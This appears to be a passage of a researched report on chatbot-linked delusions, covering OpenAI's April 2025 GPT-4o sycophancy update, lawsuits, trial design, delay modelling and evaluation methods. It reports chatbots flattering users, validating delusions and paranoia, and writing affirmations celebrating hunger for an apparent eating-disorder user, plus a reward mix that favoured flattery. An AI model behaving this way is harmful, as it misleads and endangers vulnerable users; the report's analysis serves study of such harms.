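People have less to lose by leaving a chatbot than by leaving a partner or group, which may be one reason why many of the known chatbot cases ended within months. But ChatGPT has existed only since November 2022, so no delusion about it could have lasted ten years yet, while the figures for groups include people who took decades to leave.

Shame probably delays disclosure in all three. The woman who invented a boarding school was hiding her past from people who might have helped her. A man who told his colleagues that he had changed mathematics has a similar reason to say nothing once he knows he hasn't. Hadding and colleagues' interviewees found relief in talking to other former members because they didn't have to explain everything, and the chatbot support group seems to work similarly. But shame can't explain why someone fails to see the harm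 in the first place, because it can set in only after recognition.

Unlike coercive control, chatbot cases also usually involve no perpetrator who watches the user, threatens them or plans to keep them dependent. A company may profit from long conversations, but it rarely wants a particular customer to lose touch with reality. Someone could build a chatbot to exploit people, and an abusive partner could use one as a tool, but neither happened in the cases described so far. ChatGPT therefore did not subject Brooks to coercive control, even though the delay in recognition had some of the same causes.

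Because there is no perpetrator, a relative can encourage a user to stop without planning for retaliation. There is also usually a record. Survivors of abuse and former cult members often have only their memory to set against someone else's denial, whereas a chatbot user who has kept the log can show what the chatbot said and when. The dispute between Bromley and the clinicians has lasted for decades partly because neither side had comparable records.

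## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when each party found out

OpenAI has published a nearly day-by-day account of a failed update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and withdrew it within five days because it flattered users too heavily. Possible harm to users came to light much more slowly, through journalists, a support group, courts and hospitals.

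| Date | Event | Days after release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | OpenAI's leaders receive puzzling emails from enraptured users | Before |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update | 0–1 |
| 27 April | OpenAI decides the model is misbehaving and changes its instructions | 3 |
| 28–29 April | OpenAI restores the previous version | 4–5 |
| 2 May | OpenAI explains why its tests missed the fault | 8 |
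| Early May | Rolling Stone describes people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced | About 10 |
| 7 August | The Human Line Project is collecting reports of harm | 105 |
| 26 August | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI over his death | 124 |
| 27 October | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of psychosis or mania | 186 |
| 6 November | Seven more suits follow, including Allan Brooks's | 196 |
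| December | State attorneys general write to AI companies about sycophantic and delusional outputs | About 230 |
| February 2026 | A judge coordinates 12 suits; OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | About 290 |
| September 2026 | Researchers publish the Human Line survey | About 500 |
| 7 October 2026 | Researchers publish the Vanderbilt hospital study | 531 |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight US states sue OpenAI | 538 |

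Many of the harms in these records began before 24 April or well after it, so the last column does not show how long any one harm took to discover.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed the flattery

OpenAI trains its chat models to give answers that score well on a weighted set of reward signals. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

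In a made-up example, a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the candid answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4, even though nobody asked for flattery.

Most of the checks before release gave good results. Automated tests of ability and personality looked fine, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance.

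Some of the expert testers who chat with each new model said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the favourable numbers instead of their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

New York Times reporters, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe a clearer warning than OpenAI does. Their article, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, says the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users "with over-the-top language". Managers overruled the team when the A/B test showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI says that its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. The two accounts may describe the same remarks, since over-the-top validation is sycophancy. OpenAI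 had a reason to remember the warning as vague, and employees who talked to reporters months later may have remembered it as clearer than it was.

Users complained about the update almost at once. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* includes an example from someone who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it wrote. By 30 April several journalists had contacted Willison (2025), a software blogger, about the problem. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

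The fault was probably easy to spot because it appeared suddenly. Users could compare the chatbot with the one they had used the week before and discuss the change with each other. Someone whose beliefs are shifting over several months can't easily do either. The people who posted complaints were also, by definition, those the flattery had not won over.

Willison compared OpenAI's second explanation to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. The comparison works for the software, but restoring an old version of a model doesn't restore its users' earlier beliefs. OpenAI acknowledged in that explanation that the update raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. Neither it nor OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes any attempt to find users whom the faulty version had harmed.

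### How the harm to people came to light

OpenAI received the first hint of trouble before the update. In March 2025, according to the New York Times investigation, reprinted by The Star in Malaysia, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received many emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Some believed it was shedding light on mysteries of the universe. The senders thought something wonderful was happening to them, so their emails were easy to read as unusually warm customer feedback.

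Press accounts of people in trouble also appeared quickly. Rolling Stone's came out in early May, around ten days after the release, so some people outside the company knew within weeks. But it was a collection of individual stories, and some of the trouble had been going on for a while. Kashmir Hill's June article in the New York Times, about users whom ChatGPT had sent "spiraling", prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which discussed the April update. By 21 August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025), such reports had gone viral, and mental health experts agreed that they deserved further study.

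It took longer for anyone to gather the individual stories into evidence of a pattern. The Human Line Project was collecting accounts by 7 August. In November the Times reported that it had found nearly 50 people who had suffered a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, nine of them went to hospital and three died. OpenAI had published an estimate for its whole user base four weeks earlier, on 27 October. The Times concluded that the company "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening" in the spring.

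Doctors had published individual case reports in journals by the end of 2025, including the one about Ms. A, and the Danish team posted its study of patient notes online on 20 November. The survey of Human Line reports and the Vanderbilt study came out in the autumn of 2026. Discovery latency was only part of that delay. The survey's last responses date from 2 February 2026, so analysis and publication took about seven months. The Vanderbilt team published less than six months after the date of its last notes.

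### The lawsuits

Deaths, unlike most changes of belief, have exact dates, so lawsuits over them show how long even an unmistakable harm can take to reach a court. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued four and a half months later. Fortune (2025) reports that the son of Suzanne Adams, aged 83, killed her and then himself in early August. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 11 December, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his paranoid delusions about her.

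Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old, died in April 2026, and his family sued in October. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) quotes his father as saying the family had considered him "totally safe" with ChatGPT, which he had used since 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. Investigators examined the boy's devices, but the family went without information for three months. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, his father says the chatbot convinced his son that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

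The seven suits filed on 6 November 2025 concerned both deaths and injuries to living users such as Brooks. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for a single judge to handle these cases together with the Raines' suit. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026 and added four newer cases (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the group. In August, he appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers and warned them to work together without undue delay, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

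By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 suits. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families reply that design choices, such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate, are product defects. In April a judge refused to dismiss or pause a related federal case (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

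State governments sued later than the families. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also present sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. In its account of April 2025, OpenAI described a training mistake. Both could be partly right, since the company may have produced the flattery by accident and then released the model because users liked it.

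The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had added parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and would keep working with experts and the states.

### Whether the update caused the 2025 cases

Most of the dated harms in the Human Line survey began between April and September 2025. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin and colleagues note that the sycophantic update came in April, but they say that their retrospective data can't support any conclusion about cause. (Two of them receive OpenAI funding for unrelated research, and the company had no part in the survey.)

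The faulty version was available too briefly to explain a cluster lasting six months. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, mitigated the fault with new instructions on the Sunday night and had removed the version by about Tuesday. Raine died two weeks before the release, and Anthony Tan had gone to hospital the previous December. Brooks asked his question about pi on 6 May, a week after the rollback, so it was a different version of ChatGPT that called his idea "revolutionary".

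A few days could still have been enough to start some harms. Ms. A became ill within a night or two of first using ChatGPT, and someone told by the chatbot on 26 April that he was a prophet might have kept believing it all summer. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if the update had triggered a delusion in one in a million of them, 500 people would have been affected. Their delusions would mostly have begun in the last week of April, but the survey has only the month of onset, for 86 people, so it can't separate those days from the rest of the month.

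GPT-4o was probably too sycophantic for much of the time it was in use, with the April update an especially bad version. OpenAI admits it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before April, and the emails to Altman arrived in March. Moore and colleagues found that newer models gave fewer delusional replies when they continued the same conversations. In the coordinated suits, the families' lawyers also allege that GPT-4o itself is a defective product, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*.

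In their petition to San Francisco Superior Court, the lawyers pointed out that all eight original cases involved GPT-4o and harms "in or after April 2025". This apparent pattern is weak evidence. The lawyers wanted one judge for all their cases, so they had reason to stress what the cases share. GPT-4o was also ChatGPT's default model in those months, so almost any harm linked to ChatGPT would have involved it. The claims also extend beyond GPT-4o, as Habib's last conversations took place about two months after OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT.

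OpenAI also introduced cross-chat memory in April 2025. This change fits the length of the cluster better than the faulty update does, because it stayed in place after OpenAI withdrew the update. A user who opened a new chat to get a fresh opinion might now get one shaped by the old chats. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it reported no evidence of a broad effect. Since both changes came in the same month, monthly onset dates can't show which of them contributed to the cluster, or whether either did.

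Growth in use could also produce much of the cluster without any change in the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, 700 million in August and 800 million in October. Suppose that one in a million users came to harm each month, and that half of all harms surfaced within four months, as in the earlier example. By the time the survey closed in February 2026, people would have reported about 405 of the harms that began in mid-April, 435 from mid-August, 370 from mid-October and 195 from mid-December. Counted by when the harm began, reports would peak in the summer and then fall, even though the risk to each user never changed. The real peak may be sharper, but 86 dates are too few to tell.

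If the update or GPT-4o had been the main cause, other companies' chatbots should show no similar rise. There is little evidence on this. About a third of the survey's accounts do not name ChatGPT, but Morrin and colleagues don't report onset dates by product. In Anthropic's feedback data, Claude conversations with the potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions became more common around June 2025. Claude never received OpenAI's update, so something else must explain that rise.

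The Vanderbilt study can't settle the question either. Bergson and colleagues compared cases before and after GPT-4o's first release in May 2024, not the April 2025 update. Staff recorded ChatGPT as the product in only 15 of the 28 cases in which chatbot use had worsened psychosis.

OpenAI may hold better evidence in the records of its A/B test. If it assigned users to the new version at random, it could check whether they later showed more signs of delusion than users who kept the old one. Growth, publicity and cross-chat memory should have affected both groups about equally. The test might be too small to detect a modest increase. If each group had 100,000 people, and 0.07% of them showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, that would be about 70 people per group. A doubling to 140 would stand out, but a rise to 80 could easily be chance. The difference between the groups would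 also fade once everyone received the update. Neither of OpenAI's posts includes such a comparison, but the lawsuits may force the company to disclose the records. The families' lawyers expect to collect terabytes of data and to question at least 20 of the company's staff under oath.

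## How long safety evidence takes to arrive

An A/B test lasting a few days can't detect a harm that takes weeks to develop. Academic trials of chatbots run longer, but usually for only three or four weeks. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, three quarters of the accounts that gave a length of chatbot use reported at least five months. These durations include harmless use, but they still suggest that a month of observation may be too short.

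### Trials of three or four weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied 981 adults who were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or self-chosen topics. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

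In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it at the end, even allowing for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness could have caused heavier use as well as resulted from it. The trial also first measured dependence after a week of use, so it would have missed any change in dependence during that week.

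None of the participants used ChatGPT nearly as much as the people in the best-known cases. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, whereas Allan Brooks talked to it for eight hours on the first day. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, or about 13 hours over the month, and Chad Nicholls could exceed that total in a single day at his peak. The four main outcomes were loneliness, socialising, dependence and compulsive use, so a participant who had come to believe he had made a great discovery might have scored only as less lonely.

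Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include a comparison group without a chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Overall, Replika made no significant difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their social lives more, but this measure combined helpful and harmful effects. These participants also tended to have wanted company more at the start, which may explain the link as much as any effect of Replika.

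*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger trials in Britain. In one, 2,028 adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 adults had a single conversation and answered more questions a month later. The researchers adjusted the chatbot's manner by adding a "steering vector" to the model's internal activity. At one extreme it joked, confided in the user and claimed to have feelings, and at the other it was cold and formal.

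In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Yet users of the friendlier versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month. A company that tested the friendlier chatbot for only a day would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying it and missed their growing attachment. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, though, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may have been caused more by the coming loss than by using the chatbot.

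After a month of use, users of the friendlier versions were also about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious. In the single-conversation trial the difference was less than 1 point, which could easily be chance, so a test limited to one conversation would have missed the shift. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, so this was a small shift in opinion and not a delusion. But belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme in the Human Line accounts that described delusions (47 of 102).

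Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependence. About 23% of participants showed it. For every 23 people who talked to a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more person showed the pattern. It is based on trends in people's ratings over 20 sessions and is not a diagnosis. After four weeks, the friendlier versions had made no discernible difference to emotional or social health.

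### Following users for a year

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of the companion app Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and later used them more for company and confided in them more. Heavier use at the second survey was associated with less time spent with other people in person, which was associated with lower wellbeing.

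These links were weak and don't show what caused what. Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with other people and wellbeing in the same survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already unhappy or alone. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. The study also had no comparison group of people who didn't use chatbots.

The study lost 63% of its participants, mainly because of how they were recruited. The researchers had used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and about 704 of the original participants were no longer active there, which accounts for nearly all of the 743 who dropped out. Those who returned also differed from those who didn't. The odds of returning were about 37% lower for each standard deviation of heavier use, and happier people were also less likely to return.

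Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences statistically, but acknowledge that this can't remove bias from things they didn't observe. The most important of these is what happened to people after the first survey. Suppose that 12 of the 1,182 developed delusions during the year. About four of them would be in the second survey if they returned at the same rate as everyone else, and two if they were half as likely to return. The wellbeing questions might not identify even those two, because someone whose delusion gives them an exciting mission may well agree that "I feel good most of the time".

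Participants also had to have used Character.AI for more than a month, so anyone who came to harm in the first fortnight and deleted the app could not take part. Half had used it for more than a year.

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults with depression or anxiety for up to 12 months while they used a chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Average symptoms had fallen substantially by ten weeks. But the study had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the chatbot contributed. People often seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. A large average improvement could also hide harm to a few people.

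### Why trials miss rare harms

Suppose a harm affects 0.07% of participants during a trial. This is OpenAI's weekly estimate for signs of psychosis or mania, borrowed here as a hypothetical rate of new harm. A trial of 981 people would then expect

981 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.7 cases,

and its chance of seeing none would be

(1 − 0.0007)^981 ≈ 50%.

The table shows the same calculation for the other studies. The risk is presumably higher over a year than over a month, so the two longest studies would do somewhat better than the table shows.

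| Study | People | Length | Comparison | Expected cases at 0.07% | Chance of seeing none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | Three weeks | Word games | At most 0.1 | At least 88% |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | Four weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | 0.7 | 50% |
| Kirk and colleagues, longer trial | 2,028 | Four weeks | Warmer or colder versions of the same model | 1.4 | 24% |
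| Zhang and colleagues, second survey | 439 | About a year | None | 0.3 | 74% |
| Hull and colleagues | 299 | Up to a year | None | 0.2 | 81% |

A trial with no cases of harm can still rule out a high rate. If none of 981 people come to harm, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce at least one case in a trial that size at least 95% of the time. Among a billion users, a rate of 0.3% would still mean three million people harmed.

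If psychosis occurs in 0.07% of people, a trial would need about 4,300 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. One case wouldn't prove much, because people also develop psychosis without chatbots. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a chatbot doubled the rate to 0.14%, researchers would need about 34,000 people in each of two groups. Most universities couldn't run a trial that large, but a company with a billion users could, by running an A/B test for months instead of days.

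Researchers running a trial also have a duty to protect participants. Kirk and colleagues monitored theirs continuously. If a participant in such a trial began to lose touch with reality, the team should step in, so the trial would not show what happens when nobody intervenes.

### What share of harms has surfaced so far

Outside trials, researchers have to wait for people to report harm. A simple model shows how the share of harms they can see at any moment depends on how fast new harms are increasing and how long people take to report them.

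Suppose the number of new harms grows exponentially at a yearly rate g. The number that began a years ago is then proportional to e^(−ga). Suppose also that delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m years, which means that an unreported harm is as likely to surface next month as it was in any earlier month. Of the harms that began a years ago, a fraction e^(−a/m) is still unreported. Adding up over all values of a gives

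all harms so far ∝ ∫ e^(−ga) da = 1/g

unreported harms ∝ ∫ e^(−ga) e^(−a/m) da = m/(1 + gm).

The unreported share is therefore gm/(1 + gm), which leaves

reported share = 1/(1 + gm).

This counts only harms that somebody will eventually report. If F is the fraction of all harms that anyone ever reports, the visible share of the total is F/(1 + gm).

If harms double every year, g is about 0.69. ChatGPT's audience has grown nearly that fast since April 2025, so harms would have grown at a similar pace if the risk per user stayed the same. The mean delays in the next table are assumptions, because nobody has measured the real one. The last column instead assumes that new harms start at a steady rate and that the company replaces the model after six months. For a model in use for T years, the share of harms reported by the day it is replaced is 1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m)).

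| Assumed mean delay | Share reported if harms double yearly | Share reported when a model is replaced after six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three months | 85% | 57% |
| One year | 59% | 21% |
| Two years | 42% | 12% |

With a mean delay of one year, the company would have received about a fifth of the eventual reports by the time it retired the model. Half would have arrived about 11 months after the model's release, and 90% only after more than two and a half years. If people only ever reported one in five harms, the company would know of about 4% of all harms when it retired the model.

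The exponential distribution is convenient, but delays probably don't follow it exactly. In studies of untreated psychosis, the mean delay was about three times the median, while in an exponential distribution it is only about 1.4 times. Uneven delays matter mainly because they change which harms are visible. Suppose half of the people harmed report it after one month and the other half after 23 months, so the mean is still a year. If the number of harms doubles every year, then at any given time people will have reported 94% of the harms with the short delay but only 26% of those with the long delay. Harms with the short delay will make up 78% of the reports but only half of the harms.

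A researcher who averaged the delays in those reports would get about six months instead of twelve, so early data can suggest that a harm surfaces quickly even when much of it doesn't.

### Back-calculation

AIDS researchers faced a much longer delay in the 1980s. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, usually produces no obvious symptoms for years. *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* (Sun, Nishiura and Xiao, 2020) puts the median length of this stage at 8 to 11 years without treatment. Doctors could count AIDS diagnoses, but most of those patients had caught the virus long before. *Extending Bayesian back-calculation to estimate age and time specific HIV incidence* (Brizzi, Birrell and colleagues, 2019) explains that nobody could count infections directly, because the date of infection was unknown and many infected people had not been diagnosed.

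The statisticians Brookmeyer and Gail proposed working backwards from the diagnoses. If I(s) is the number of infections at time s, and f(t − s) is the probability that AIDS appears after a delay of t − s, the number of new AIDS cases at time t is

A(t) = ∫ I(s) f(t − s) ds.

Researchers know A from diagnoses and take f from patients whose date of infection is known. They then look for the history of infections, I, that best explains the diagnoses.

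Suppose the delay were much shorter, with 10% of patients diagnosed in the year of infection, 30% the next year, and the remaining 60% the year after that.

| Year | Diagnoses | Explained by earlier infections | Left over | Estimated new infections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 300 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 1,200 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the first year, the 100 diagnoses are 10% of infections, so 1,000 people were infected. Those people also account for 300 of the second year's diagnoses. The other 200 are 10% of that year's new infections, so there were 2,000. In the third year, new infections halve to 1,000, but diagnoses more than double. In total, 4,000 people have been infected, and 2,100 of them have not yet been diagnosed.

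The most recent estimate is the most sensitive to small changes in the data. If doctors had diagnosed 1,400 people in the third year instead of 1,300, the estimate of new infections that year would have been 2,000 instead of 1,000. Sun and colleagues note that back-calculation is especially uncertain for recent years when an epidemic has just begun. Estimates of harm from chatbots are similarly uncertain for recent months, the months a company most needs to know about.

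The estimated number of infections also depends on how the delays between infection and diagnosis are distributed. If only 5% of patients got a diagnosis in the year of infection, the first 100 diagnoses would imply 2,000 infections. *The Impact of Uncertainty in the AIDS Incubation Period* reports that three groups of patients gave substantially different estimates of the delay. All three estimates fitted the AIDS counts equally well but implied quite different totals of people infected. A good fit to the counts therefore can't show that the assumed delay is right.

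Later researchers improved the estimates by using each patient's CD4 count at diagnosis. HIV gradually destroys CD4 immune cells, so the count indicates roughly how long ago the infection began. A chat log could show when a delusion began, often more precisely. Researchers do not yet have the group of users they would need to estimate the delay distribution. They would need logs from many users and the dates when each first told someone or saw a doctor. They would preferably enrol these users before anything went wrong, because a sample of people who have already reported harm contains too many short delays.

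Even with this information, the method would be harder to apply to chatbots. Untreated HIV usually leads to AIDS, but someone can drop a false belief without telling anyone. Back-calculation can estimate only the harms that will eventually surface. The delays can also change over time. New HIV drugs lengthened the time from infection to AIDS in the 1990s, and researchers had to revise their models. The publicity around Brooks's case probably shortened some delays, at least for users with similar delusions, so a distribution of delays measured in early 2025 could be wrong by the end of that year.

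### How long it takes with medicines

Drug regulators have long experience of finding harms after a product goes on sale. According to MDedge, a medical news site, most of the main trials behind US drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. These trials are about as large as the chatbot trials and often several times as long, but they still miss many problems.

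Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) summarises a study by Downing and colleagues of the 222 new medicines that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved from 2001 to 2010. By February 2017, about a third of them had been subject to new safety measures, 123 in all, including 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and three withdrawals. Among the affected medicines, the median time from approval to the first measure was 4.2 years. Measures were significantly more common for psychiatric medicines than for others.

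The 4.2 years include the time it takes for enough people to take the medicine, for some to come to harm, for doctors to report it, and for the regulator to decide what to do, so they cover more than the delay patients experience between harm and its discovery. The figure is also affected by right truncation, because Downing and colleagues could observe a medicine approved in late 2010 for little more than six years. If its first warning came in year eight, they would have counted it as unaffected. With longer follow-up, the median would probably rise.

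*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports a shorter median time to a safety action, 2.2 years, for more recent drugs, cancer treatments approved from 2011 to 2020. This doesn't establish that regulators now find harms sooner. The figure includes ordinary additions to a drug's list of warnings, which Downing and colleagues didn't count, and these drugs had reached the market through a faster route.

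*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers medicines that at least one country took off the market. For those launched after 1960, the median time from launch was four years to the first published report of an adverse reaction and ten years to the first withdrawal. Both intervals were shorter for more recent medicines. Better monitoring may be part of the reason, but truncation would produce the same trend even if monitoring had not improved, because a medicine launched five years before the end of the study could be on the list only if it was withdrawn within five years.

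Harm from chatbots should in some ways be easier to detect than harm from medicines. A popular chatbot reaches hundreds of millions of people within weeks, so even rare harms should soon produce many cases, and the company already holds a record of what each user experienced. But a medicine stays chemically the same for decades, so a warning after four years still protects future patients. GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for 21 months, and OpenAI altered it several times in that time. Fang and colleagues published their trial a month before the faulty update of April 2025, so even a reassuring result would have applied to an earlier version.

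### Testing without waiting for people

Developers can't wait two years for evidence about a model they will replace in six months, so researchers have looked for tests that take days. One approach is to have another model play the user. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 simulated users for a test called SIM-VAIL. Each combined one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as mania or psychosis, with one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, producing 810 conversations of at most ten exchanges. Another model then scored every reply for risk.

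Risky behaviour was most common with simulated users who had mania or psychosis, and it increased as conversations went on. Some of this increase probably occurred because the simulated users had instructions to draw out a failure. To test this, the researchers rewound conversations to just before the first seriously concerning reply and softened the user's last message, which would be impossible in a real trial. The chatbot's next reply became much safer. Replacing the concerning reply with a safer one helped less, and that improvement lasted for at least five more exchanges.

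The scores are reasonable but not precise. Clinicians' scores correlated only modestly with one another (0.41), and the model's scores matched individual clinicians' scores slightly better than that. Clinicians judged only 1% of the exchanges they saw to be clearly artificial.

Simulated users can show how a chatbot tends to behave, but not how it affects a person, because they don't lose sleep, stop seeing friends or have relatives who object. Weilnhammer and colleagues say that their results aren't predictions about individual users. Because the simulated users were designed to provoke failures, the results also can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users are harmed. A simulated conversation of ten exchanges has about 20 messages, whereas the 19 people whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied averaged more than 20,000 messages each.

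In *DelusionEval* (August 2026), Moore and colleagues avoid the artificial user by replaying real chat logs. But at each point in a log, the earlier replies given to the new model are the old chatbot's, not its own. The method therefore can't show how the user would have responded to the new model, or whether a candid first answer would have made the later ones unnecessary.

In the original passages, which came mostly from GPT-4o, 86.2% of chatbot replies showed the delusional behaviours the test measures. When the researchers reran GPT-4o on the same passages, the figure was only 50.3%. They had chosen the passages because the original replies were harmful, so a rerun would look better even if nothing had changed. The rerun also lacked ChatGPT's memory and hidden instructions, which may have made the original replies worse. A newer model's score should therefore be compared with 50.3%, not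 86.2%. GPT-5.4, at 15.6%, is still a large improvement.

Moore and colleagues warn that a good score on their test doesn't mean a model is clinically safe. The test covers behaviours seen in 18 people whose harm had already come to light, so it can quickly show whether a new model repeats a known fault. But if a future model harms people in a new way, such as by gradually changing their values, the test won't cover that harm until some of them have noticed it and donated their logs.

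Hamilton Morrin and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that tests should judge how a conversation develops and not just how it ends. Many tests grade a single reply, and longer ones often stop after five exchanges. The paper compares such testing to an alcohol programme that helps only people who are already jaundiced. A test could record the exchange at which a chatbot first endorses a delusion, whether it later corrects itself, and how long any warning lasts. In October 2025, OpenAI published results from a similar test, which covered conversations about suicide and self-harm across 40 exchanges. The August version of GPT-5 got worse as these conversations lengthened, while the October version was more stable.

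They also argue that even long transcripts aren't enough, because two people can write almost the same words in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Researchers should therefore ask people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, and how strongly they want to continue, and later find out how they slept. These measures could reveal a change before anyone is seriously harmed. But nobody yet knows how well a small rise in certainty after one conversation predicts a delusion three months later, and only a long study could show this.

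For the longer term, *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* proposes that clinicians report suspected cases as they occur, and that patients who agree donate their chat logs and let researchers link the logs to their health records. Such a system would take years to capture the slowest cases, and it would miss people who never see a clinician. But for each patient, it could show when the delusion first appeared in the log and when a doctor first heard about it. With enough of these pairs of dates, researchers could begin to estimate the delay distribution from measured delays instead of assumed ones.

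## Incident reporting rules and harms noticed late

Laws that require AI companies to report serious harm could supply such dates too. Companies mostly have between two and 15 days to report, counted from the day they become aware of the harm, so a report can be on time even if the delusion it describes began a year earlier. Most of the laws also define harm in a way that would exclude a delusion that develops slowly.

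### Two duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including death and serious harm to a person's health. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report these incidents. Article 55 places a separate reporting duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

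*Article 73*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These rules apply to high-risk systems. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally one, so nearly all the cases described so far would fall outside them. A therapy chatbot sold as a medical device could be high-risk, but for medical devices Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights and leaves harm to health to the medical device rules.

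Article 73 will have little effect for now. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

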